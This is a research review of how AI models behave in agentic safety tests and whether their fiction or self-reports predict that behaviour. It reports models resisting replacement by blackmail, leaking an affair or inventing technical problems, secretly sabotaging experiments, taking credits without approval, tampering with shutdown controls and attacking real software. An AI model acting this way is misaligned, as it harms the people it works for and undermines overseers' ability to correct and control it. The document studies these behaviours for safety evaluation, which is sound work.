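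Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave models a simulated research job in which they might object to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. The samples are too small to show a difference, but the results don't support simply assuming that suspicious models look too good and raising their misbehaviour scores to compensate.

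### Is the scenario a story?

Chekhov is credited with the rule that a gun on stage in the first act should go off by the last. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenario might create a similar expectation. The prompt puts the important facts close together, so a model may be inclined to use all of them, especially an executive's affair.

nostalgebraist, who had just published *the void*, thought the whole exercise was unserious. Almost everything in the text concerns the coming shutdown, with little of the clutter of a real inbox, and a model might react dramatically because the text seems to be building up to a dramatic reaction. It was also unclear what real situation the scenario was supposed to stand for.

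The commentator Zvi collected the replies in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the purpose was to find failures, and that Claude shouldn't blackmail people even in unrealistic situations. He accepted that much of the behaviour probably came from the underlying model predicting how such a text would continue, perhaps as fiction, but he didn't regard that as an excuse. Zvi agreed. This is a reasonable defence of the scenario as a safety test. It is much less helpful to anyone who wants to use the scenario as a criterion, because if Hubinger is right, the genre reading may explain a large part of the result.

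nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenario to be more realistic. In the new versions, a company was switching one feature of its product from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, and the staff behaved more professionally. Claude blackmailed someone in only 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the change in only about half. In other runs, it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical problems with the switch. nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original results, and harder to explain as the model playing a dramatic role.

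Then nostalgebraist deleted a passage from the system prompt that asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs of one rewritten version without the passage, the model no longer tried to preserve itself. In the original scenario, blackmail persisted without the passage, as Aengus Lynch, who led the original research, also reported. In some settings, one sentence can apparently determine whether a model resists replacement. A researcher who used only one wording might rank models by how they respond to that sentence.

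Summerfield and colleagues criticised this area of research more generally, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such things would happen by chance. Enthusiasm faded after Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. Summerfield and colleagues think contrived scenarios may prompt models in a similar way, and they note that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal.

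They also suggest a control that would suit a criterion task well. Much of what seems sinister in these experiments comes from the cover story. People call it shutdown resistance when a model wavers over conflicting instructions about shutting down, but they don't worry when it wavers over conflicting advice about which dessert to recommend. A researcher could give models both versions and count only the extra misconduct in the shutdown version as evidence about shutdown.

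Their last objection is that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be law-abiding offstage. Hubinger accepted the analogy but concluded that if a model plays characters, the aims of its default character, the Assistant, matter most for safety, and that it makes sense to talk about that character's beliefs and desires. Hubinger also agreed that controls are essential for measuring how often a model tends to misbehave, but argued that they matter less in a search for any failure at all. A prediction test needs the rate of misbehavior, because a single striking transcript is enough for a safety warning but can't be correlated with anything.

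Anthropic's aims seem to have been partly rhetorical. A member of its alignment team said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scenarios that researchers select for their effect on an audience are likely to make good stories, and a criterion task should be as unlike a story as possible.

### A plainer kind of task

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed much less dramatic tasks. They study instrumental behaviour, meaning actions that would help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. The model works at a computer terminal with files, logs, policy documents and small tools. The prompt gives it a job but leaves out the shortcut, which the model has to discover for itself.

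The researchers used seven tasks. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The model is supposed to scale back services and request an extension, but it could instead take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, the model has to submit analyses before its virtual machine closes, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls to gain time. The researchers scored the tasks mainly from the final state of the system, which avoids having another model interpret a transcript.

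Each task came in eight variants. Ten models attempted every variant three times, for 1,680 runs, and took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The variants show what made a difference:

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | +15.7 points |
| Policy permits the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Policy is vague about the shortcut | +4.8 points |
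| Success is critical | 0.0 points |
| Existential framing, added to critical stakes | −0.5 points |

Blocking the official route raised the shortcut rate from 4 runs in 210 to 37, while raising the stakes had no effect. When the shortcut was permitted, models took it 7.6 points less often if it was no longer useful. Raising the stakes should have had a large effect if the models were following the conventions of a thriller, so these results fit better with models taking shortcuts to finish their task. They can't rule out small effects of drama, because shortcuts were so rare at baseline.

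The transcripts support the same conclusion. In 74 of the 83 cases where a transcript review supported the score, the model had tried the official route first. When the budget fell 500 credits short and the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the credits and said that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The reviewers found only 11 runs in which the model clearly remarked on being in a test, and ten of those involved no shortcut. Models may have had suspicions that they didn't express.

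A researcher would need to adapt these data before using them as a criterion. The 5.1% includes the variants in which the policy allowed the shortcut, so taking it wasn't misconduct. The tasks are also short and have no live users, and none quite matches the replacement dilemma. It may be easier to match the stories to the tasks than the tasks to the stories, by asking for a story about an AI that must finish its work before its machine closes, or one whose department runs out of money. These stories would avoid the usual plot about a threatened AI, which is probably an advantage.

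### How a dramatic task produces a false success

Two models could differ in how closely they follow genre conventions even though neither tends to resist replacement in ordinary work. When a researcher asks for a story about a doomed AI, the model that follows conventions closely writes an escape, and the other writes a quiet handover. The researcher then gives both models a task with a secret affair, a ruthless executive and a five o'clock deadline. The first model recognises the genre and blackmails the executive, while the second drafts a polite handover note. The story score predicts the test results perfectly, but both models would behave the same in ordinary work.

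The prediction still has some value, because real emergencies can be dramatic, and a model that commits blackmail whenever a situation resembles a film plot is dangerous. But the researcher would have learned how the model responds to dramatic text, and might wrongly assume that it behaves the same way in all its work as an agent.

Using two criterion tasks with the same dilemma, one dramatic and one plain, would help show whether genre explains the link between stories and actions. Genre is the likely explanation if story scores predict misconduct in the dramatic task but not in the plain one, and becomes less plausible if they predict both about equally well. The plain task must produce enough misconduct for a fair comparison, since a low correlation could otherwise just mean that misconduct was rare.

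### Across models and within one model

Stories could predict actions in two senses. Models that write darker stories might behave worse than other models, which would matter to a company choosing between models. Or a single model might misbehave in the same dilemmas as its characters, which would matter to a company deciding which jobs to give a model it already has.

One can be true without the other. In this invented example, the figures are the percentages of stories and tasks that involve misconduct:

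| Dilemma | Model P, stories | Model P, tasks | Model Q, stories | Model Q, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 70% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Budget cut | 60% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Missed deadline | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 60% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Model P writes darker stories than Model Q and behaves worse, so the stories rank the models correctly. But within each model, they rank the situations in reverse order. Replacement produces the most misconduct in stories and the least in practice. Someone who used P's stories to decide when to supervise it would watch it during replacement, when it behaves best, and leave it unsupervised near deadlines.

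Genre could produce this pattern, because replacement is a stock theme of science fiction and a missed deadline isn't. A match between one model's stories and its actions can also mislead, because some dilemmas tempt almost any agent more than others do, and most writers can guess which. A useful check is whether P's stories predict P's actions better than Q's stories do. If Q's stories predict them just as well, the predictions rely on general knowledge about temptation, not on anything specific to P.

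The within-model test is easier to enlarge because its sample size is the number of dilemmas, and a researcher can write another fifty dilemmas much more easily than find another fifty models. Running the same three dilemmas a thousand times each would measure the six rates for P very precisely but still leave only three points to correlate.

### The arithmetic of a prediction test

The usual measure of how well one score predicts another is the correlation coefficient, r. If x is a model's story score and y its rate of misconduct in the task,

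r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and the sums run over all the models. Models that are above average on both scores, or below average on both, push r towards 1. All the figures in the examples that follow are invented.

Suppose the true correlation between stories and actions is 0.6. No researcher will observe it directly, because both scores contain random error. A score's reliability is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences, and unreliable scores weaken the observed correlation:

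observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

With reliabilities of 0.7 for the stories and 0.8 for the task, a true correlation of 0.6 would be expected to appear as 0.6 × √0.56, or about 0.45. If the stories were only as reliable as human achievement stories are over several weeks, at about 0.30, it would appear as 0.29. A weak result can therefore come from noisy measurement, which researchers can reduce by collecting more stories. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the number of stories would raise their reliability from 0.7 to 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7), or about 0.82. The task also needs enough runs. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, a sample of 20 will contain no misconduct 36% of the time. Lynch and colleagues, who used 20 runs per model, warn that this is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models by it.

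The number of models limits the result even more. Suppose a study of 12 models finds r = 0.5. To get a 95% confidence interval, statisticians convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, using Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Here z is 0.549 and the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.104 to 1.203, which converts back to correlations of about −0.10 to 0.83. The study is therefore compatible with stories predicting actions very well or not at all. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the interval would exclude zero only with at least 16 models, and with 50 models it would still run from 0.26 to 0.68.

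That calculation also assumes that the models are independent, which they rarely are. Models from one company often share training data, methods and sometimes a base model, so testing three of them is a bit like surveying three siblings about their upbringing. If families have m members each, and siblings' scores correlate at ρₓ for stories and ρᵧ for actions, a rough estimate of the effective number of models is

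n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρᵧ]

If 12 models come in families of three and both sibling correlations are 0.8, they are equivalent to about five independent models (12 / 2.28). With five independent models, the interval around r = 0.5 would run from −0.68 to 0.96.

Existing results show how a single model family could create a misleading correlation between stories and actions. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 66% of all cases. *StoryScope* found that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the bleakest settings of the models it compared. Combining these findings would probably show a correlation between bleak fiction and bad behaviour, but it would rest almost entirely on Gemini, whose bleak settings and shortcuts might come from unrelated features of its training. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat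 the gap between Gemini and the other models as a general fact about model families.

### Holding genre constant

Now suppose the researcher also has a genre score for each model, which measures how strongly it expects AI characters to rebel, whoever the author is. Stories correlate with actions at 0.5, stories with genre at 0.7, and actions with genre at 0.6. The partial correlation estimates how closely stories and actions are related among models with the same genre score:

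partial r = (r_story,action − r_story,genre × r_action,genre) / √[(1 − r²_story,genre) × (1 − r²_action,genre)]

The numerator is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.08 and the denominator is √(0.51 × 0.64) ≈ 0.571, so the partial correlation is about 0.14. The genre score alone accounts for most of the apparent predictive validity. With 12 models, the interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.50 to 0.68, so a study of that size couldn't show whether the stories predict anything beyond what genre does.

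The partial correlation of 0.14 may still be too high. If the genre score has a reliability of 0.8, controlling for it removes only part of the effect of each model's tendency to follow genre. Correcting for that measurement error lowers the partial correlation to about −0.05.

One argument against controlling for genre is that a model might have acquired a real tendency to resist replacement from reading science fiction. Its stories and actions would then agree because of genre, and holding genre constant would remove the tendency the researcher wanted to find. The partial correlation measures only whether stories improve on a forecast from genre. If they don't, researchers have a reason to skip the stories, but they can't conclude that the model is safe.

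### When every model passes

The correlation r is undefined if all the models behave the same. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a blackmail rate of zero in Anthropic's scenario, so among those models y always equals ȳ, and the numerator and denominator of r are both zero. Their stories might differ in ways that matter in other situations, but the blackmail scenario can't show that.

Harder tasks help, but they may still not reveal differences between models. In *Instrumental Choices*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts, even when the official route was blocked. Zero shortcuts in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so two models with the same score might differ, but finding out would take thousands of runs.

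A researcher could also count milder acts. In the simulated research job that Lynch and colleagues used, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and, once, Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered with the experiment. Nine models other than Gemini, including Kimi K2.6, interfered openly in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, for example by putting the work on hold without permission and telling the team. Those rates vary enough to correlate with a story score. But an AI that openly stops work it objects to is different from one that secretly sabotages it, so the researcher would have to code the two separately in the stories as well.

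## What is known about whether a model's words predict its actions

No published study seems to have scored a model's stories about AI and then measured how the same model behaves in agentic tasks, though this is based on a narrow search of recent papers that may have missed something. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it compares what models say about themselves with what they do.

A few studies contain part of the missing design. Kundu and Goswami collected stories from two models but didn't observe either model acting. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) observes agents during an investigation that always has the same four stages and the same four kinds of action (reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around), and changes only the surrounding story. Because the agents don't write the stories, this design can show whether a story affects an agent,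 but not whether an agent's own stories predict its actions.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) asked models what interested them, then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms. The rooms held letters on different themes, one of which matched the model's stated interests. This design is the most adaptable, because replacing the interview with a request for stories would come close to the missing test of whether stories predict actions, at least for a preference as harmless as what to read.

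### The case against questionnaires

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that good answers about a dilemma reveal little about how an agent would handle it. They criticise common safety tests that briefly describe a situation and ask the model to judge or choose an action. In one example, the model plays a babysitter and can either keep the child safe or expose them to something potentially lethal. A current chat model would very likely choose the safe option, whatever it might do with tools.

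An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, carries out its commands and often stores its notes. Anyone who infers an agent's safety from a questionnaire makes two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the model's answers predict how it will behave in real situations once it has a scaffold. The second, situation-generalization, is that its behaviour in some real situations predicts its behaviour in others.

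Almost every safety test, including tests of agents, relies on situation-generalization. A few test drives tell us a lot about a car because it will respond in much the same way tomorrow. But a model that handles a thousand inboxes properly may still do something terrible in an unusual one, and that one failure can matter more for safety than the thousand successes.

Scaffold-generalization is a more specific problem for questionnaires. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that it holds because answering and acting differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. To illustrate the difference in inputs, they describe an AI that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it will. In the agent version, the model sees a lunch invitation for one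 o'clock, an open fire safety policy, and a cheerful email mentioning that everyone will move to a new model tomorrow. Nobody tells the agent that the move concerns it or that it has a choice to make.

The outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a short list of answers, while an agent builds its own course of action from small steps, many of which look harmless. An agent also adapts to feedback from its environment, whereas a questionnaire normally ends after one reply. Internal processing can differ too, because the agent's scaffold can prompt the model to plan, reason and consult its memory before it acts.

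The empirical evidence for these differences is uneven. Models are very sensitive to wording, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a general survey, notes that word order or a comma can change their answers. If a model's answer to a dilemma changes when the dilemma is reworded, at least one of the answers must be a bad forecast. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite large effects of scaffolds on ability. One scaffold raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, and in another study a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, against 3.9% for a similar model without them. But these results concern ability, and a model that becomes much better at puzzles might be just as willing to deceive people as before.

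The evidence on willingness is more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models often refused harmful requests in chat but carried out the same requests as agents, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. In both cases, the chat results alone would have made the models seem safer than they were as agents.

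Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their argument and evidence preliminary, and say that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question. The list of differences can't answer that question, because a measure can predict something it doesn't resemble. For example, achievement scores from the stories people write about pictures have some relationship to career success, even though writing such a story is very different from running a business. The differences do show that nobody should assume a questionnaire predicts an agent's behaviour until someone has checked.

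### How much of this applies to stories

A story is longer and more open than a questionnaire item, so some of these objections lose force:

| | Questionnaire | Story | Agentic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A brief description that spells out the dilemma | A brief request, with the details left to the model | Long, cluttered material in which the model has to notice the dilemma |
| Output | Usually a choice from a list | Anything the model can describe | Commands that change something |
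| Interaction | One reply | Many events, all written by the model | Feedback that the model doesn't control |
| Internal processing | Often an immediate answer | Planning a plot | Planning a job, often with memory and tools |

Stories have an advantage over questionnaires because they mostly avoid the objection about fixed answers. The prompt doesn't offer a choice between copying itself and accepting its fate, so if the character forges an email or asks a lawyer for help, the model generated that action itself.

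The objection about inputs is, if anything, stronger for stories. A request for a story about an AI facing replacement is shorter than most questionnaire items, and it makes replacement the subject. The model writes the memo about the replacement into the story, so it can make sure the character finds it. An agent might have a strong tendency to resist replacement but never show it because it took an email about its replacement for routine news.

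Stories also don't solve the problem of interaction, because the model writes both the character's actions and their results. A character may try three ways of escaping and learn from each failure, but the model decides which attempts fail. If the character guesses a password, the model decides whether the guess is right. An agent's wrong guess can unexpectedly lock the account and alert the security team, and the agent then has to decide whether to stop.

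A further objection to questionnaires is that they require a model to know how it would behave and to report this honestly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that models know, partly because a model's original training text can't contain records of a model that didn't exist yet. They grant that models have some self-knowledge. After suitable training, models have predicted their own answers better than other models could, and have described habits they were never taught to describe, such as writing insecure code. Writing a story doesn't require a model to predict its own behavior, so stories could be informative even if the model's self-knowledge is poor.

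A model's story could only be informative about its actions if the same tendencies shape the character's choices and the model's own choices as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think a similar assumption about questionnaires is probably false, namely that a model processes a description of a situation much as it would process the situation itself. The assumption is harder to defend for stories, because the model must also write a good story. They also count MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from choose-your-own-adventure games, as a questionnaire, so a fictional setting doesn't exempt a test from their criticism.

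### Comparing what models say with what they do

Several groups have measured both models' words and their actions. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve chat models standard personality questionnaires, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, the model answered a moral dilemma and then was given it again with a user's opposing opinion attached.

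Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Still, chance alone would make only about 5% of the links significant at the usual threshold, so some traits probably did track behaviour, though not in the way they do in people. The largest Qwen model matched the human pattern 82% of the time and was the only model that did clearly better than chance.

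Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable (coefficient 3.95), but they gave way to users about as often as before (0.03, indistinguishable from zero). If instructions change a model's stories as easily as its self-descriptions, a system prompt could make the model write about gentle AIs without changing how it acts.

A personality questionnaire designed for humans may be the wrong instrument for a language model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces one based on things that chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered the 300 items 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary writing. The questionnaire scores were highly reliable, but their average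 correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

Contreras also found that, on a trait called responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The models seem to rate responsiveness by a common standard that people don't fully share. If a model coded both the stories and the records of the agentic task, the two scores might agree because it applied such a standard to both. Human coders should therefore read at least a sample of each.

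A model's self-reports may not predict its behaviour even when the questions closely match that behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios, each testing the preference in the original statement. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in the scenarios.

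Research on values has found similar gaps. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with their choices among 14,784 actions that expressed particular values, and found substantial mismatches that varied by value, culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that, across 4,941 scenarios, having models reason about their values before responding generally didn't help. Correcting the finished response worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

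In that last study, the "action" was dialogue the model wrote for the scenario, which is nearly a story. The study therefore compared two kinds of words, and they still disagreed. This weakens the case for questionnaires, but it leaves open whether the stated value or the dialogue would better predict what the model does with tools. Because the two can differ, fiction might be a better predictor than self-description, as some psychologists believe it is in people.

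### When the words are still on the page

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected that the earlier study had asked the wrong questions. Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations rarely above about 0.20, while statements of intention do better, at about 0.47. So they asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

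They tested eleven models with 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire wordings each, and measured whether a model's behaviour changed along with its answers. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is about as good as in humans. Honesty here meant whether a model's confidence in its answers was justified and consistent. They then moved the task to a new conversation:

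| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the models answered the questions fairly similarly whether or not the task followed in the same conversation, but their behaviour in one arrangement was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Answering the questions had apparently changed how they behaved. Overall, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive relationship between answers and behaviour when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

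Suppose a model writes a story about an AI that heroically escapes, and the researcher then gives the model an agentic task in the same conversation. If the model resists replacement during the task, the story may have prompted it to do so. The researcher therefore needs to run the task in a new conversation that contains no trace of the story. This is also usually closer to real deployment, where an agent rarely has its own fiction in its context.

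In the implicit bias results, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped associations, and did so just as consistently across conversations. A score that reliably predicts the opposite behavior still has predictive validity, as long as the researcher knows in advance that the relationship is inverse. Models whose stories contain placid AI characters might similarly resist replacement more than others. But a researcher who proposed this only after seeing the results would repeat the clinicians' mistake of counting both outcomes as a success.

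Prediction was also easier in these experiments than it would be in a shutdown study, because the researchers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to predict and none of the tasks involved tools. The correlations describe changes within one model as its settings and prompts vary, so they don't establish that the model with the most cautious answers also acts most cautiously.

### Agents with tools

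*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' self-reports with their behaviour. The agents could search the web, run code and question a simulated user while handling everyday requests, such as limiting a child's screen time. The researchers recorded 18 models on 86 tasks and classified each model's habits on 23 points, including whether it asked questions before answering and what it did when the user's requirements conflicted. They then asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described their usual behaviour.

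On average, the models picked their own most common behaviour on 50.9% of the points, compared with 33.3% for random choices. GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 16 of 23 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8, which is about what guessing would achieve. So a model's words contain some information about how it acts as an agent. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Predicting each model's behaviour from the most common behaviour among the other models might be as accurate as the self-reports. If so, the self-reports would contain information about how AI agents generally behave, but little that is specific to each model.

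The agents' habits were stable enough to predict. Song and colleagues built a profile of each model from a tenth of the tasks, and 80% of the time it was closest to the same model's profile on the remaining tasks. The habits were also hard to change. Training a small Gemma model on records of Claude Opus 5 at work hardly moved its profile towards Claude's. Random behaviour therefore can't explain the weak self-reports, at least for ordinary working style. Misconduct is much rarer and may be less consistent.

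A model's words and actions can diverge even within one task. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that used websites and similar interfaces. An agent might mention sustainability in its reasoning, notice which options were labelled eco-friendly, and weigh the trade-off, but its final choice still tended to be convenient and easy to justify, especially when a discount or promotional badge stood out. A story about a shopper would have no such badge unless the model included one.

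The gap between what a model says and what it does also appears when the stakes are higher. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, recreated a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software. The model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

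People often do things they believe are harmful, so judging an act harmful doesn't commit anyone to avoiding it. The result therefore bears mainly on one part of a story score, the narrator's verdict. If a model can call an attack harmful and still carry it out, the narrator's condemnation of a rogue AI is only weak evidence that the model would behave safely.

### When words and actions improve together

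The best evidence that a model's words can track serious misconduct comes from *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic trained experimental models on different amounts and mixtures of documents about its constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why, and then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. The models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and beliefs also tended to do better in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic took this as a sign that they had absorbed some of the constitution's content and not just memorised it.

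This shows that answers and conduct can be related, but not that answers would predict differences between unrelated models. The experimental models differed mainly in how much of one kind of training they had received. If that training improves both answers and conduct, the two scores will rise together even if they are otherwise unconnected. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it doesn't predict reading ability among adults.

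The figures below are invented:

| Model | Score for answers about values | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model, no documents | 40 | 60% |
| Company A's model, some documents | 60 | 40% |
| Company A's model, many documents | 80 | 20% |
| Company B's model | 75 | 20% |
| Company C's model | 80 | 70% |
| Company D's model | 85 | 20% |

Among Company A's models, those that give better answers blackmail less, with a correlation of −1. Among the models from companies B, C and D, the correlation is zero. Company C may have trained its model to discuss values well without doing anything about how it behaves as an agent. Someone who generalized from Company A's models would expect C's model to blackmail people 20% of the time, which is far from the actual rate.

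Still, the same work suggests that chat and agentic behaviour are connected. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The AI had no tools in these conversations and faced no dilemma of its own. This training cut the average rate of misconduct across three agentic tests, including blackmail, from 22% to 3% or less. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better, the rate fell only to 19%.

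However, Anthropic's account of the original failure supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat without tools, and Anthropic concluded that this had been sufficient for chat but not for agents. Together, the two results suggest that chat training can affect how a model acts as an agent, particularly when it explains the reasons for acting well, but that a company can't count on it. A model's good answers in chat are therefore ambiguous, because they could have come from training that carries over to its actions or from training that doesn't.

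Models deliberately trained to misbehave, called model organisms, would allow a cleaner test of whether stories reveal a model's dispositions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend using them to check whether a safety test detects anything. A researcher could train one copy of a model to resist replacement in agentic tasks, leave another copy unchanged, and ask both for stories. If the stories looked the same, they would not have revealed a disposition that the researcher knew was there. Anthropic's experimental models would be less suitable because some were trained on fiction about admirable AIs, and their stories might improve simply because their training included better examples.

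A test of whether a model's stories predict its actions also has to establish whom the stories are about. After training its models on documents, Anthropic found that they answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The difference remained after Anthropic added high-quality examples to the chat training, and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic thinks this is because the model still doesn't fully identify with the Claude character.

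If two ways of asking about the same values produce different answers, at most one can accurately predict what the model does. Story prompts can vary further, because the protagonist could be Claude, an unnamed AI or a narrator who says "I". A researcher could request all three and test which best predicts the model's behavior in the agentic task. Without that test, it remains possible that a story about an unnamed AI reflects what the model expects of AIs in general, even if its stories about Claude would help predict its own conduct.

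## Replacing the AI protagonist with a human

The most direct control for genre is to replace the AI protagonist with a human. A researcher asks a model for two stories with the same dilemma. In one, an AI learns that its company will replace it next month. In the other, a bookkeeper learns that her company will dismiss her next month and has already hired her successor. If AI characters resist mainly because of science fiction, the bookkeeper should resist less often.

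Suppose the model writes 100 stories of each kind, and 60% of the AI characters resist replacement, compared with 45% of the human ones. Without the human stories, a researcher might have taken the whole 60% as a sign of the model's own attitude to replacement. The comparison suggests that most of the 60% can be explained without reference to AI, because the model often writes human characters who resist too, which leaves a gap of 15 points to explain.

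The gap is harder to measure than either rate. Its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. With 20 stories of each kind, it would run from about −16 to 46.

Ranking models by their gaps is harder still. If the AI and human rates each have a reliability of 0.7 across models, vary by the same amount, and correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the gap is only (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. It is lower because subtraction removes the effect of storytelling habits that the two rates share but keeps the random error in both. If the gaps failed to predict what models do in agentic tasks, noise would be the first explanation to rule out.

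Some of the coding rules also need to change, because a human bookkeeper can't copy herself to another server. She can still hide files, forge a memo or threaten her manager, so coders can compare secret rule-breaking by human and AI characters.

### What the gap could mean

The 15-point gap could come from a trope, because the model was trained on more stories about machines that fight back than about bookkeepers who do. It could also come from the stakes, since the AI character faces deletion while the bookkeeper would only lose a job. Or the model's own tendencies could be more likely to appear in a character that resembles it, which is the only one of these explanations that would make the gap evidence about the model.

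A researcher can test the stakes by varying them separately from the protagonist. These figures are invented:

| | Loses the job | Ceases to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45% | 57% |
| AI | 48% | 60% |

Here, the difference in stakes accounts for almost all of the original 15-point gap. An AI that the company moves to another department resists only 3 points more often than the bookkeeper. This is probably the fairest comparison in the table, because a story in which a company kills its bookkeeper belongs to a different genre, and most readers would want her to resist.

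Other protagonists help to separate the remaining explanations. The table shows how often each should resist, compared with an AI that faces deletion:

| Protagonist | If the cause is a trope | If it is the stakes | If it is identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot due for scrapping | Similar | Similar | Lower |
| An old sheepdog the farmer plans to put down | Lower | Similar | Lower |
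| An AI with the model's own name | Similar | Similar | Different |

A fourth option is to describe the agent in the prompt only by its job, such as "the night clerk", and see whether the model makes it a human or a machine.

Each of these characters has its own genre conventions. Dogs in fiction are loyal, so a sheepdog might accept its fate for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Results for robots may depend heavily on the details of the plot, so a single robot story would be a poor basis for any conclusion. *ABHBench* (2026) gave twelve models dilemmas that set an android's survival against human interests. In one version, seven of the twelve were more likely to refuse to kill the android, but the models readily sacrificed androids in two other versions.

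### The AI's name

Some direct evidence indicates that the name matters. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and varied the name of the AI it was playing. The model misbehaved much more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

Anthropic's explanation is close to the genre reading. Anthropic thinks the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on its pretraining prior, the expectations it learned in pretraining about how a text continues. In this explanation, safety training taught good conduct to a character called Claude, and using another name weakens the connection to that character.

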